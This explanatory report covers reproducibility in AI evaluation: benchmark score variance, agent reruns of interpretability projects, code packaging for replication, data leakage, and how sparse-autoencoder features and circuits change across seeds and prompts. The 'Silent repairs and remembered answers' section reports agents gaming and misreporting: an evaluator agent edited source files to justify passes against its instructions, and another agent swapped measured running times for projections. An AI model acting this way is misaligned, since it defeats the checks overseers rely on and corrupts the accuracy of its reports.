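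Evaluators have to choose between comparing models fairly and finding out how much one model can do. Keeping the harness and budget fixed makes a comparison fairer. But if a developer wants to claim that its model cannot carry out a dangerous attack, a weak harness or small budget makes the claim too easy to support. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup for claims about what a model can do, and describes a score that still rises with the budget as a lower bound. OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators test its models, but this advice would tend to make them look more dangerous.

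Computing resources can also change scores even when the model, harness and token budget stay the same. An agent that briefly needs more memory than its container allows will fail on a system that enforces the limit strictly but can continue on a more lenient one. Anthropic measured this noise in coding tests in 2026. Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method when they recalibrated version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the agents needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. They set the time limit for every task at eight hours.

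When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reported the type of machine and the resource limits it used. It guaranteed each task the resources the benchmark specified and stopped a container only if it used more than three times that amount. It ran all 89 tasks five times and reported a score of 59.1%. A laboratory that treated the specified resources as a strict maximum could get a lower score and still believe it had run the same test. In more than 200,000 runs of a software-repair benchmark, the AI company AI21 found that resource limits and seeds materially affected the results. The problem is worse for tests of how much an agent can speed up a program. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that even the benchmarks' own reference solutions gave different results on different machines.

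Sometimes the benchmark changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' ranking. So the old version was adequate for choosing between agents but not for deciding whether one had passed a fixed danger threshold. Terminal-Bench now uses a three-part version number. If the first part changes, for example because a prompt or memory limit has changed, evaluators have to run the agents again. If only the second part changes, they can regrade the saved runs, and if only the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

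### How large a difference matters

Even with identical settings, two laboratories will get slightly different scores, because a model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Statisticians call this within-item variance. Items also differ in difficulty, which creates between-item variance. Both appear in METR's data on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, where GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

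If a test has n items and the model attempts each one K times, then

variance of the mean score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

Suppose a test has 200 items. The model passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its average score is 60%. Every item's pass rate is 0.3 away from this average, which makes the between-item variance 0.3², or 0.09. The within-item variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy items and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the hard ones, or 0.15 on average. With one attempt per item, the variance of the score is (0.09 + 0.15) / 200 = 0.0012. The standard error is the square root of that, about 3.5 percentage points.

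This standard error applies when estimating how the model would do on other items of the same kind. If a second laboratory uses the same 200 items, their difficulty is the same in both runs, so between-item variance does not contribute to differences between the scores. Scores from reruns then have a standard deviation of only the square root of 0.15 / 200, or 2.7 points.

A difference between two laboratories includes chance variation from both, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the gap that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

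| Attempts per item | Standard error, new items | Variation between reruns, same items | Gap that suggests a real discrepancy, same items | Same, if each laboratory draws its own items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 2.7 points | 7.6 points | 9.6 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.8 points |

If two laboratories score 60% and 66% on the same items and each ran the test once, the gap could easily be chance. If each made five attempts per item, the gap is probably not chance, and they should look for a difference in the model version, harness, budget or scoring. If they used different items, a 6-point gap would be unsurprising even with five attempts per item.

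A gap below the threshold doesn't prove that the two setups are equivalent. If a difference in settings shifts the score by 5 points, two laboratories that each run the same items once have only about a 25% chance of seeing a gap above the 7.6-point threshold. With five attempts per item, the threshold falls to 3.4 points, and they have about an 80% chance of exceeding it.

Given these numbers, the 5% rule in inspect_evals also looks strict. If it means 5 percentage points, a perfect copy of this 200-item test would fail the rule about one time in five when each team ran it once. If contributors ran only a random 40 items and compared their score with one for all 200, the copy would fail about half the time.

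For 500 items with the same mix of difficulty as this simple example, the formula predicts that reruns will vary by 1.7 points, close to the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 software-repair tasks. They warned that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, to choose K, the number of attempts per item. They run 100 random items ten times each, estimate the variance within and between items, and increase K until the within-item variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-item variance. In their example, the between-item variance is 0.09. Five attempts bring the divided within-item variance down to 0.03, and ten bring it down to 0.015, after which more attempts would add little.

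For the same money, adding new items may be better than making more attempts at each one. Five attempts at each of 200 items take 1,000 runs and give a standard error of 2.4 points, while one attempt at each of 1,000 items gives 1.5 points. Repeats are more useful for checking whether another laboratory got the same result on the same test.

The formula assumes that attempts and items are independent. A server that slows down for an afternoon can cause dozens of failures at once, and several tasks built from the same template may share a flaw. In either case, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula's estimate. METR accounts for related tasks by grouping them into families, giving each task in a large family less weight, and resampling whole families when it calculates its margins of error.

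When a gap exceeds the threshold, the two laboratories can compare pass rates item by item and read the logs for the items with the largest differences. If a model passed ten items on nearly every attempt in one laboratory and never in the other, a missing tool or a strict time limit is a likely cause. A small drop across all the items would suggest a cause that affects every request, such as a new version of the model or a different temperature.

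## Thirty interpretability projects rerun by an AI agent

Checking an interpretability study usually means running the researchers' code, and few reviewers have the time. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, gave the job to an AI agent called MechEvalAgent. They tried it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a model carry out a task. The projects came in three groups of ten:

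- replications by an AI research agent, which received the goal and hypothesis of a known study and had to plan and run its own experiments
- open-ended projects by the research agent, on questions with no known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm
- repositories that human researchers had published alongside their papers

Many of the projects look for a circuit, the set of model components and connections said to carry out a particular task. For example, given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". The published circuit for this task has 26 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

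### What the agent checks

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It goes through a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items in three parts:

| Part | Examples of items |
|---|---|
| Coherence | the conclusions match the recorded results; the code carries out every step of the plan; the main results have error bars or a statistical test |
| Reproducibility | each block of code runs without error; no block repeats another; a new run gives numbers within 5% of the originals |
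| Generalisability | the finding holds for at least one example on a new model, and for at least one on new data |

An agent reruns each project in a fresh session from its plan and code. It can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares the new results with the original ones. Bai and colleagues ran each automated check three times and counted an item as passing only if it passed all three times.

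More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item, but the problems were less serious than these figures suggest. Many reproducibility failures were ordinary programming errors, such as a missing package or an array of the wrong shape, and the research agents often fixed them in the next block. The main coherence failure was a lack of error bars or statistical tests. All 20 agent-run projects and four of the ten human ones failed that item, which accounts for the full 80%.

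Other failures were more serious. In its replication of the "John and Mary" study, the research agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a project on unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. One human-written repository, on making models forget a concept, lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper. Another had a notebook that wouldn't open because of missing brackets.

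### A correlation of 0.66 or 0.72

One agent-run project looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". The research agent evaluated its circuit by logit correlation and reported 0.66. MechEvalAgent found an overlapping circuit but got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs.

The cause was one line of code, `for ex in examples[:20]`, which scored only the first 20 examples. The report didn't mention this limit. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and scored the full dataset. The project's human reviewer reported no problem.

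Rerunning the original script would have scored the same 20 examples again. MechEvalAgent detected the problem only because it followed the instructions instead of copying the code exactly.

The higher score favours the circuit, so the research agent gained nothing by leaving examples out. The gap may also be due to chance. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across examples, its standard error with 20 examples is about 0.1. An error bar would have shown readers this uncertainty, and an artifact contract that required a score for every example would have stopped the run.

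### How well the agent did against people

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the same projects with the same checklist, one person per project. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for the agent-run projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

Some of the agent's advantage came from reading code closely. One reviewer criticised a research agent for switching to a larger version of GPT-2 without explanation, but the code showed that it switched only if the first model failed to load. People were better at noticing when a number did not support the claim made about it. In a project on multilingual instructions, a reviewer saw that an effect of +0.13, presented as general, came from a single translation task.

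Many of the 51 extra problems may be minor. The agent objected to copied blocks of code that the reviewers accepted, so they agreed on whether code was duplicated in only 30% to 40% of projects, leaving about 20 disagreements on that item alone. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137 extra problems.

The strict pass rule inflates the failure rates too. If the agent had a 2% chance of wrongly failing a flawless project on each check, the project would have about a 49% chance of at least one failure across 11 reproducibility items and three independent runs. When Bai and colleagues counted an item as failed only if at least two of the three runs failed it, agreement with the reviewers rose to 89.4%.

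Under the strict rule, MechEvalAgent agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it works, because most items pass. The 30 projects faced roughly 600 items. If each of the 87 problems was one failed item, the reviewers passed about 85% of the items, and a program that passed everything would have agreed with them about as often as MechEvalAgent did. The agent also found 67 of the 87 problems, which is better evidence that it works.

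Agreement fell to about 45% when Bai and colleagues gave the evaluator only the final report, or let it read the code but not run it. Part of this drop was inevitable, since an evaluator that can't run code has little basis for passing an item about whether the code runs. For a large fraction of papers in *ReproRepo* (2026), agents that read the repositories without running any code still found at least one obstacle that human users had reported. They often found the right area of the code but not the exact cause.

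The reviewers were also authors on the paper. Each project had only one reviewer, so the study can't show how often two reviewers would have disagreed. The generalisability items are also easy to pass, because the agent could try up to three alternative models or datasets and needed only one successful example.

### Sharing code and data

Before agents could do this work, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried it by hand on 30 of the most cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They ruled out eight because the data or hardware was out of reach, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. An experiment counted as a match if it gave the same numbers or led to the same conclusion:

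| What the researchers shared | Studies | All completed experiments matched | Some matched | None matched | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If partial matches count as successes, the success rate was 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%) because there were so few studies. The team finished every experiment for only three of the 22 studies, and one of the successes is based on only one experiment out of ten.

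Unclear data hindered reproduction more than untidy code did. The team reproduced none of the five studies whose online dataset didn't match the one described in the paper. It at least partly reproduced all four studies whose code didn't specify random seeds. Seeds may still matter, because the team could notice a missing seed only when it had the code, and having the code already made success likely.

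In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They reached this estimate by applying Gundersen and colleagues' two success rates, from 22 studies, to the whole field, and didn't rerun any experiments themselves.

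Tests with agents show a similar pattern. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers with code, data and trained weights, and on 27% where it had to train the model itself. For papers without released code, the best rate was 15%. Computing time was rarely the obstacle, as failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

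### Errors that a rerun repeats

Sharing code doesn't prevent data leakage, a common error in which a model's training or testing gives it information it wouldn't have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The model scored well in testing but would be of little use for patients who hadn't yet been diagnosed.

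Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They also reanalysed four papers in which complex models appeared to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information about the test cases reached the model. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

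Anyone who reran those papers' code would have got the published scores. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* shows this by reimplementing methods from five papers on judging image and video quality. The reimplementations scored much lower than the originals, but deliberately adding leakage to them reproduced the published scores of four of the papers.

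An interpretability study can also have leakage, for example if a researcher uses the test examples to choose which components to include in a circuit. MechEvalAgent's checklist has a general item on whether the code handles data correctly, but none specifically about leakage.

### Turning a paper's code into a package

MechEvalAgent produces a list of faults, so the next person still has to fix them. *ReproBridge*, which researchers at Google and the University of Waterloo published in November 2026, keeps the repairs. Its agents turn a paper and its code into a package with four parts:

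- a corrected copy of the code
- instructions and scripts for setting up the software and data
- a launcher for each experiment, which runs it and extracts the right number
- a guide that explains each setting and lists every change to the code

Separate agents write down what each experiment should measure, build the software environment, run the experiments, and assemble the package. A reviewing agent checks the work at three points. If the paper and the code conflict, the agents follow the paper and flag the difference. In one case, the paper gave a learning rate of 0.0001 and the code used 0.001.

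To test the packages, the team took 36 papers from the 2026 edition of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The protocol called for five people to measure each result independently. A later result counts as reproduced if it falls within

x̄ ± the larger of 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 1% of x̄

Here x̄ is the average of the five human measurements and s is their standard deviation. If people got accuracies of 79, 79.5, 80, 80.5 and 81, an agent's result has to fall between 77.6 and 82.4. The test used only the 1,029 of 1,463 results whose published number also fell within the range.

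New agents then tried to reproduce these results, either from the original code or from the package. An auditing agent rejected numbers that did not come from a genuine run. The averages over three evaluations were:

| Model | Original code | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |

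The average rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, and weaker models gained most. In one repository, the code assigned all 10,000 validation images to the same class without raising an error. Gemini got an error measure of 8.90 with that code and 2.29 with the package. The paper reported 2.30.

Good packaging helps an agent more than a record of earlier work alone. In a smaller test on 12 papers, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 73.9% of results when it started from the original code, 81.2% when it started from another agent's working folder with the result files removed, and 93.0% when it had the full package. Removing any one of the package's four parts lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points.

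These rates are much higher than RECLAIM's, but the two tests aren't comparable. ReproBridge kept only results that people had already reproduced, and the tests used different models and limits. ReproBridge also tested only agents, so its results don't show how much time the packages would save a human researcher. Packages can also make results worse. Across the four models in the first evaluation, 813 failures became successes, but 136 successes became failures.

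### Starting from the claim alone

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for interpretability research, with a library of 32 standard methods. Wang and colleagues gave the system the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the paper or its repository, so it had to design its own experiment. Success would therefore be a replication, which is stronger evidence for a finding than a rerun of the original code.

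Three human experts scored how reliable each attempt was:

| Aspect | Mechanist's average score |
|---|---|
| Use of data, including whether training and test sets overlap | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

Mechanist's scores were about 9% to 13% higher than those of Claude Code working without it. Claude Code sometimes changed the method. For example, it used Contrastive Activation Addition in an experiment that called for Recursive Feature Machines. On safety papers, Mechanist scored only 67.4% overall, compared with 48.2% for Claude Code.

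The scores measure how well the systems did the research, not how many of the 16 claims they confirmed. A system could score well with a careful experiment that contradicted the original if it explained the discrepancy plausibly.

### What cheap reruns change

Building a ReproBridge package cost about $140 per paper in model fees. At that price, packaging all 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would cost about $3 million, plus processor time. A conference could instead ask authors to run such a check before submitting, the main use the ReproBridge team proposes. With reuse alone, the savings for the three Claude models would cover the cost of the packages after 8 to 13 rounds of reproduction.

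Cheap reruns also let reviewers try variations, such as using the full dataset instead of 20 examples. In AI safety, this helps most with studies of open-weight models, because outside agents can't get closed models' weights.

An agent's rerun is also an experiment that someone may need to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found released code for 83% of the systems but released seeds and full run records for only 38%.

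### Silent repairs and remembered answers

If an agent repairs published code that doesn't run and then reports success, readers will think the original code works. Such repairs were common in the ReproBridge test, where agents changed the code in 113 of 144 sessions that started from the original repositories and in 54 of 144 that started from packages. In early runs of MechEvalAgent, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes, but it still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly.

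Agents should therefore work on a copy of the code and save every change, as ReproBridge's agents do. A report can then separate code that ran as published from code that ran after repairs, and readers can judge whether a repair changed the experiment.

An agent may also have memorised the published answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six published circuits. Its explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the studies, and it could guess other answers from superficial cues. Three of the six tasks, including the one about John and Mary, were also among MechEvalAgent's replication projects. Memorisation could explain why the research agent endorsed the "John and Mary" hypothesis despite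 a score of −4.2%.

One way to measure how much an agent relies on memory is to ask for the answer without giving it the tools or data to compute it. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test based on astrophysics papers, found that models gave the right answer without computation less than 9% of the time. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked a model for published effect sizes without giving it the data, and found that memory made little difference to the results.

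Auditors can also trace each number to the run that produced it. RECLAIM gives a score of zero to any agent that copies a number from the paper. In the ReproBridge test, two people checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones, 33 of them from sessions that used the original code. In one set, an agent replaced measured running times with projections, so 32.5 seconds became 206. The main auditing agent caught 31 of the 39 and wrongly rejected four valid results.

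An agent can reach the published answer honestly and still be wrong, because the paper may be wrong. One paper described an attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. In a test that rewards agreement with the paper, an agent that remembered the published label would score higher than one that reported this measurement.

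## Sparse autoencoders and circuits recomputed with new seeds and data

An agent that reruns an interpretability study with the original code, data and seed should find the same features or circuit. If it changes only the seed, or draws a new sample of prompts, it may find quite different ones. Researchers have measured how much the results change for circuits and for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features.

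### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer of GPT-2 small, a token's activation is a list of 768 numbers. Most of them respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few features, chosen from thousands it has learned. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept.

The encoder turns an activation h into feature strengths z, and the decoder turns those back into an approximate activation ĥ:

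z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and b to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, which some types of sparse autoencoder omit, penalises using too many features. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the activation when it is active.

The function σ sets most feature strengths to zero, and it differs between the two main types of autoencoder. Suppose four features start with strengths of 3, 1, −2 and 0.5. A ReLU autoencoder sets only the negative value to zero, so it relies on a penalty on the total strength to keep most features inactive. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 keeps the two largest values, 3 and 1, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty.

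Training starts from random weights, which the seed determines. Many sets of features can give a similarly low loss, and the starting weights influence which set training produces.

Safety researchers want features they can monitor or suppress, such as one that is active when a model writes something false. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite the more ambitious hope of listing every feature in a model and then checking, for example, that it will never lie. This approach would work only if there were one correct list and autoencoders could find it.

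### Same model, same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

The order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so they first paired the features of the two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees but is far higher than chance would produce, since two random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.15 of zero.

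On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two runs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of their features. Adding more runs only slowly increased the share of features with a match. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the closest feature in the other run related to word fragments. A researcher with only the second run might never have learned that the country-name feature existed.

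ReLU autoencoders shared more features between seeds than TopK ones, even when both used a similar number of features per token. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% overlap on GPT-2, but they used ReLU autoencoders with fewer features. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as they added features and rose as they trained for longer.

### How often a feature reappears

Comparing two runs doesn't show whether a missing feature is rare or was just unlucky. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. All 96 saw the same data in the same order. The researchers took one run as a reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95, counting a match when the decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Then

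reappearance rate = runs with a match / other runs

A feature with a match in 57 of the 95 other runs has a reappearance rate of 57/95, or 0.6.

The average rate was about 0.75. Of the features, 52% were "stable", with a rate of at least 0.95, and 10% were "unstable", with a rate of 0.05 or less. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the model and autoencoders were smaller, and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

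The type of autoencoder made a large difference here too:

| Type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cut-off for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU features reappeared most reliably, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens of training data.

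A good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features would reappear if the autoencoder were retrained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were enough for nearly the same reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

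### Whether the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues removed features and measured how much this harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Even so, removing unstable features had little effect, while removing stable ones did much more harm. Many unstable features responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

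The researchers also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of the resulting features could still accurately predict when the features would be active, but few of the features reappeared under new seeds. An accurate description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

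As a group, however, unstable features occupy a subspace (a smaller set of directions within the 768-dimensional space) that recurs from run to run, so they are not simply noise. The main directions of one run's unstable features described a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

Suppose one run finds three features at right angles to each other, and another run finds different directions that span the same three-dimensional space. If one of the new directions lies exactly midway between the first three, its cosine with each of them is 0.58, so it matches none of them even though both runs found the same space.

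Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they crowded into a two-dimensional plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while the crowded ones reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can make features unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

### A dictionary built from several seeds

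Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build a more stable set of features, or dictionary:

1. Collect the features from several runs, skipping any whose cosine with one already in the pool is 0.7 or more.
2. Calculate how often each feature in the pool appears across the runs.
3. Keep the 16,384 most frequent features.
4. Train the new autoencoder briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

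The pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on two standard tests, one of which measures how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, and slightly worse on two others. A modest number of runs was enough to remove most unstable features.

The final training step made some of the chosen features less likely to reappear, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. The pool also favours common features by design, so a researcher looking for a rare dangerous behaviour should keep the discarded features, which may include the relevant one.

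### When the most important features are the least stable

Researchers often choose features to study by removing each one and ranking them by the damage this causes. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this method can favor features that don't recur in another run. In five of the ten models they tested, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

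The cause is that some tokens produce enormous activations, nearly all in one direction. An autoencoder can reproduce that direction with a single feature or with several whose sideways components cancel. Removing one of those several features leaves the sum far from the original activation, so each looks essential, although autoencoders trained with other seeds use different combinations.

These features made up only about 1% of each dictionary, so random samples like those of Gerasimov and colleagues would contain few of them. That probably explains why unstable features did little damage in one study and ranked highest in the other.

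Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving the suspect features out of the ranking worked nearly as well and required no retraining.

The same direction can inflate reconstruction scores. One autoencoder on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

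Even a feature that reappears may not have the same effect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) studied vision models, removing a feature and, separately, its closest match from another run, then comparing the changes in the model's output. Li counted the two features as equivalent if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and number of features, 12% to 70% of pairs met this criterion.

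Many of the failures were poor matches to begin with. A simple rule predicted at least 96.6% of the results correctly, but it required a cosine of 0.96 between decoder directions and 0.71 between encoder directions. A researcher therefore needs a stricter test than the usual cosine of 0.7 to claim that two features do the same thing.

### Circuits found on different prompts

To find a circuit, researchers score each connection in the model by how much it affects the answer, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections. Testing every connection directly is slow, so most use a faster approximation, such as EAP-IG.

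In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for the circuit each time. They did this for three small models and three tasks, including the one about John and Mary.

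They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. At that value, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72 of the 128 connections that appear in either.

Part of the variation came from the model itself. In exact tests on GPT-2, a typical connection's effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the faster approximation, effects often varied by more than their average size.

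The settings could matter even more. On one Llama model, some combinations of settings gave circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit was below 0.1. Those circuits had fewer than 20 connections, so a few differences were enough to lower the overlap sharply.

### Three kinds of variance

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate three problems.

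Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind. Wu and colleagues propose a scoring method, CEAP, to reduce it. CEAP and EAP-IG gradually change the input from an altered prompt to the original and measure at each step how sensitive the answer is to a connection's value. EAP-IG multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in that value. CEAP multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the change during that step and adds the results.

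Suppose a connection's value rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the answer's sensitivity to it is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the sensitivity is 10. EAP-IG multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change, which gives 6 × 1 = 6. CEAP multiplies the sensitivity by the change in each step and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8. This is closer to the connection's real effect because the answer is highly sensitive only while the value is hardly changing.

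Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they were not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour.

Rephrasing variance is how much a circuit changes when the same task is worded differently. A better scoring method may not reduce it, because the model actually uses different connections for different wordings. When GPT-2 had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence patterns fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Wu and colleagues applied the circuit from a sentence about senators to one about teachers and a parent, and the model then favoured the wrong form of the verb.

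Méloux and colleagues had found more agreement between paraphrases, with an average overlap of 0.80. But they compared circuits averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase the verb task, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences.

Sample-wise variance is the variation in a circuit's score from one prompt to the next, and it is mostly harmless. The usual score is

unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|

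If the full model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.55, the score is 0.1. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.06, the gap is still 0.05, but the score is 5. A very bad score on one prompt may therefore mean only that the model had little preference between the answers.

### What a fixed seed can and can't show

If a developer publishes its code, data and seed, and the training is deterministic, anyone can regenerate the same list of features. But regenerating the list doesn't test whether a different seed would have produced the same one.

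Autoencoders trained with the same seed can show false agreement. Google DeepMind used one seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another team found that features in neighbouring layers of those models matched well, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to that result.

In circuit research, fixing the seed may do little to make analyses agree. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for GPT-2's "John and Mary" circuit with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2%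 of the time. Standardising the seed lowered this by only 0.09 percentage points, while standardising the measure of success lowered it to 59.4%.

The seed in Mahale's study only selected the prompts, and the study covered one model and one task. Much of the disagreement also came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed about 27% of the time.

### Useful tools or facts about the model

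One response is that features don't have to be unique. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up a model's activity, and that there may be others. Suppose a developer suppresses feature 4,512 and the model's rate of false statements falls from 10% to 2%. That result holds for the saved autoencoder even if another seed wouldn't produce the same feature, and an outsider with the file can check it.

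But safety claims are often about the model itself, such as "Feature 4,512 is how the model represents deception." If that feature appears in only one run of ten, the evidence for the claim is poor. "We searched the features and found none for deception" is riskier, because another seed might produce one. If a feature appears in 60% of runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing it, but five independent runs have only about a 1% chance of all missing it. If it appears in 30% of runs, the chance that all five miss it is 17%.

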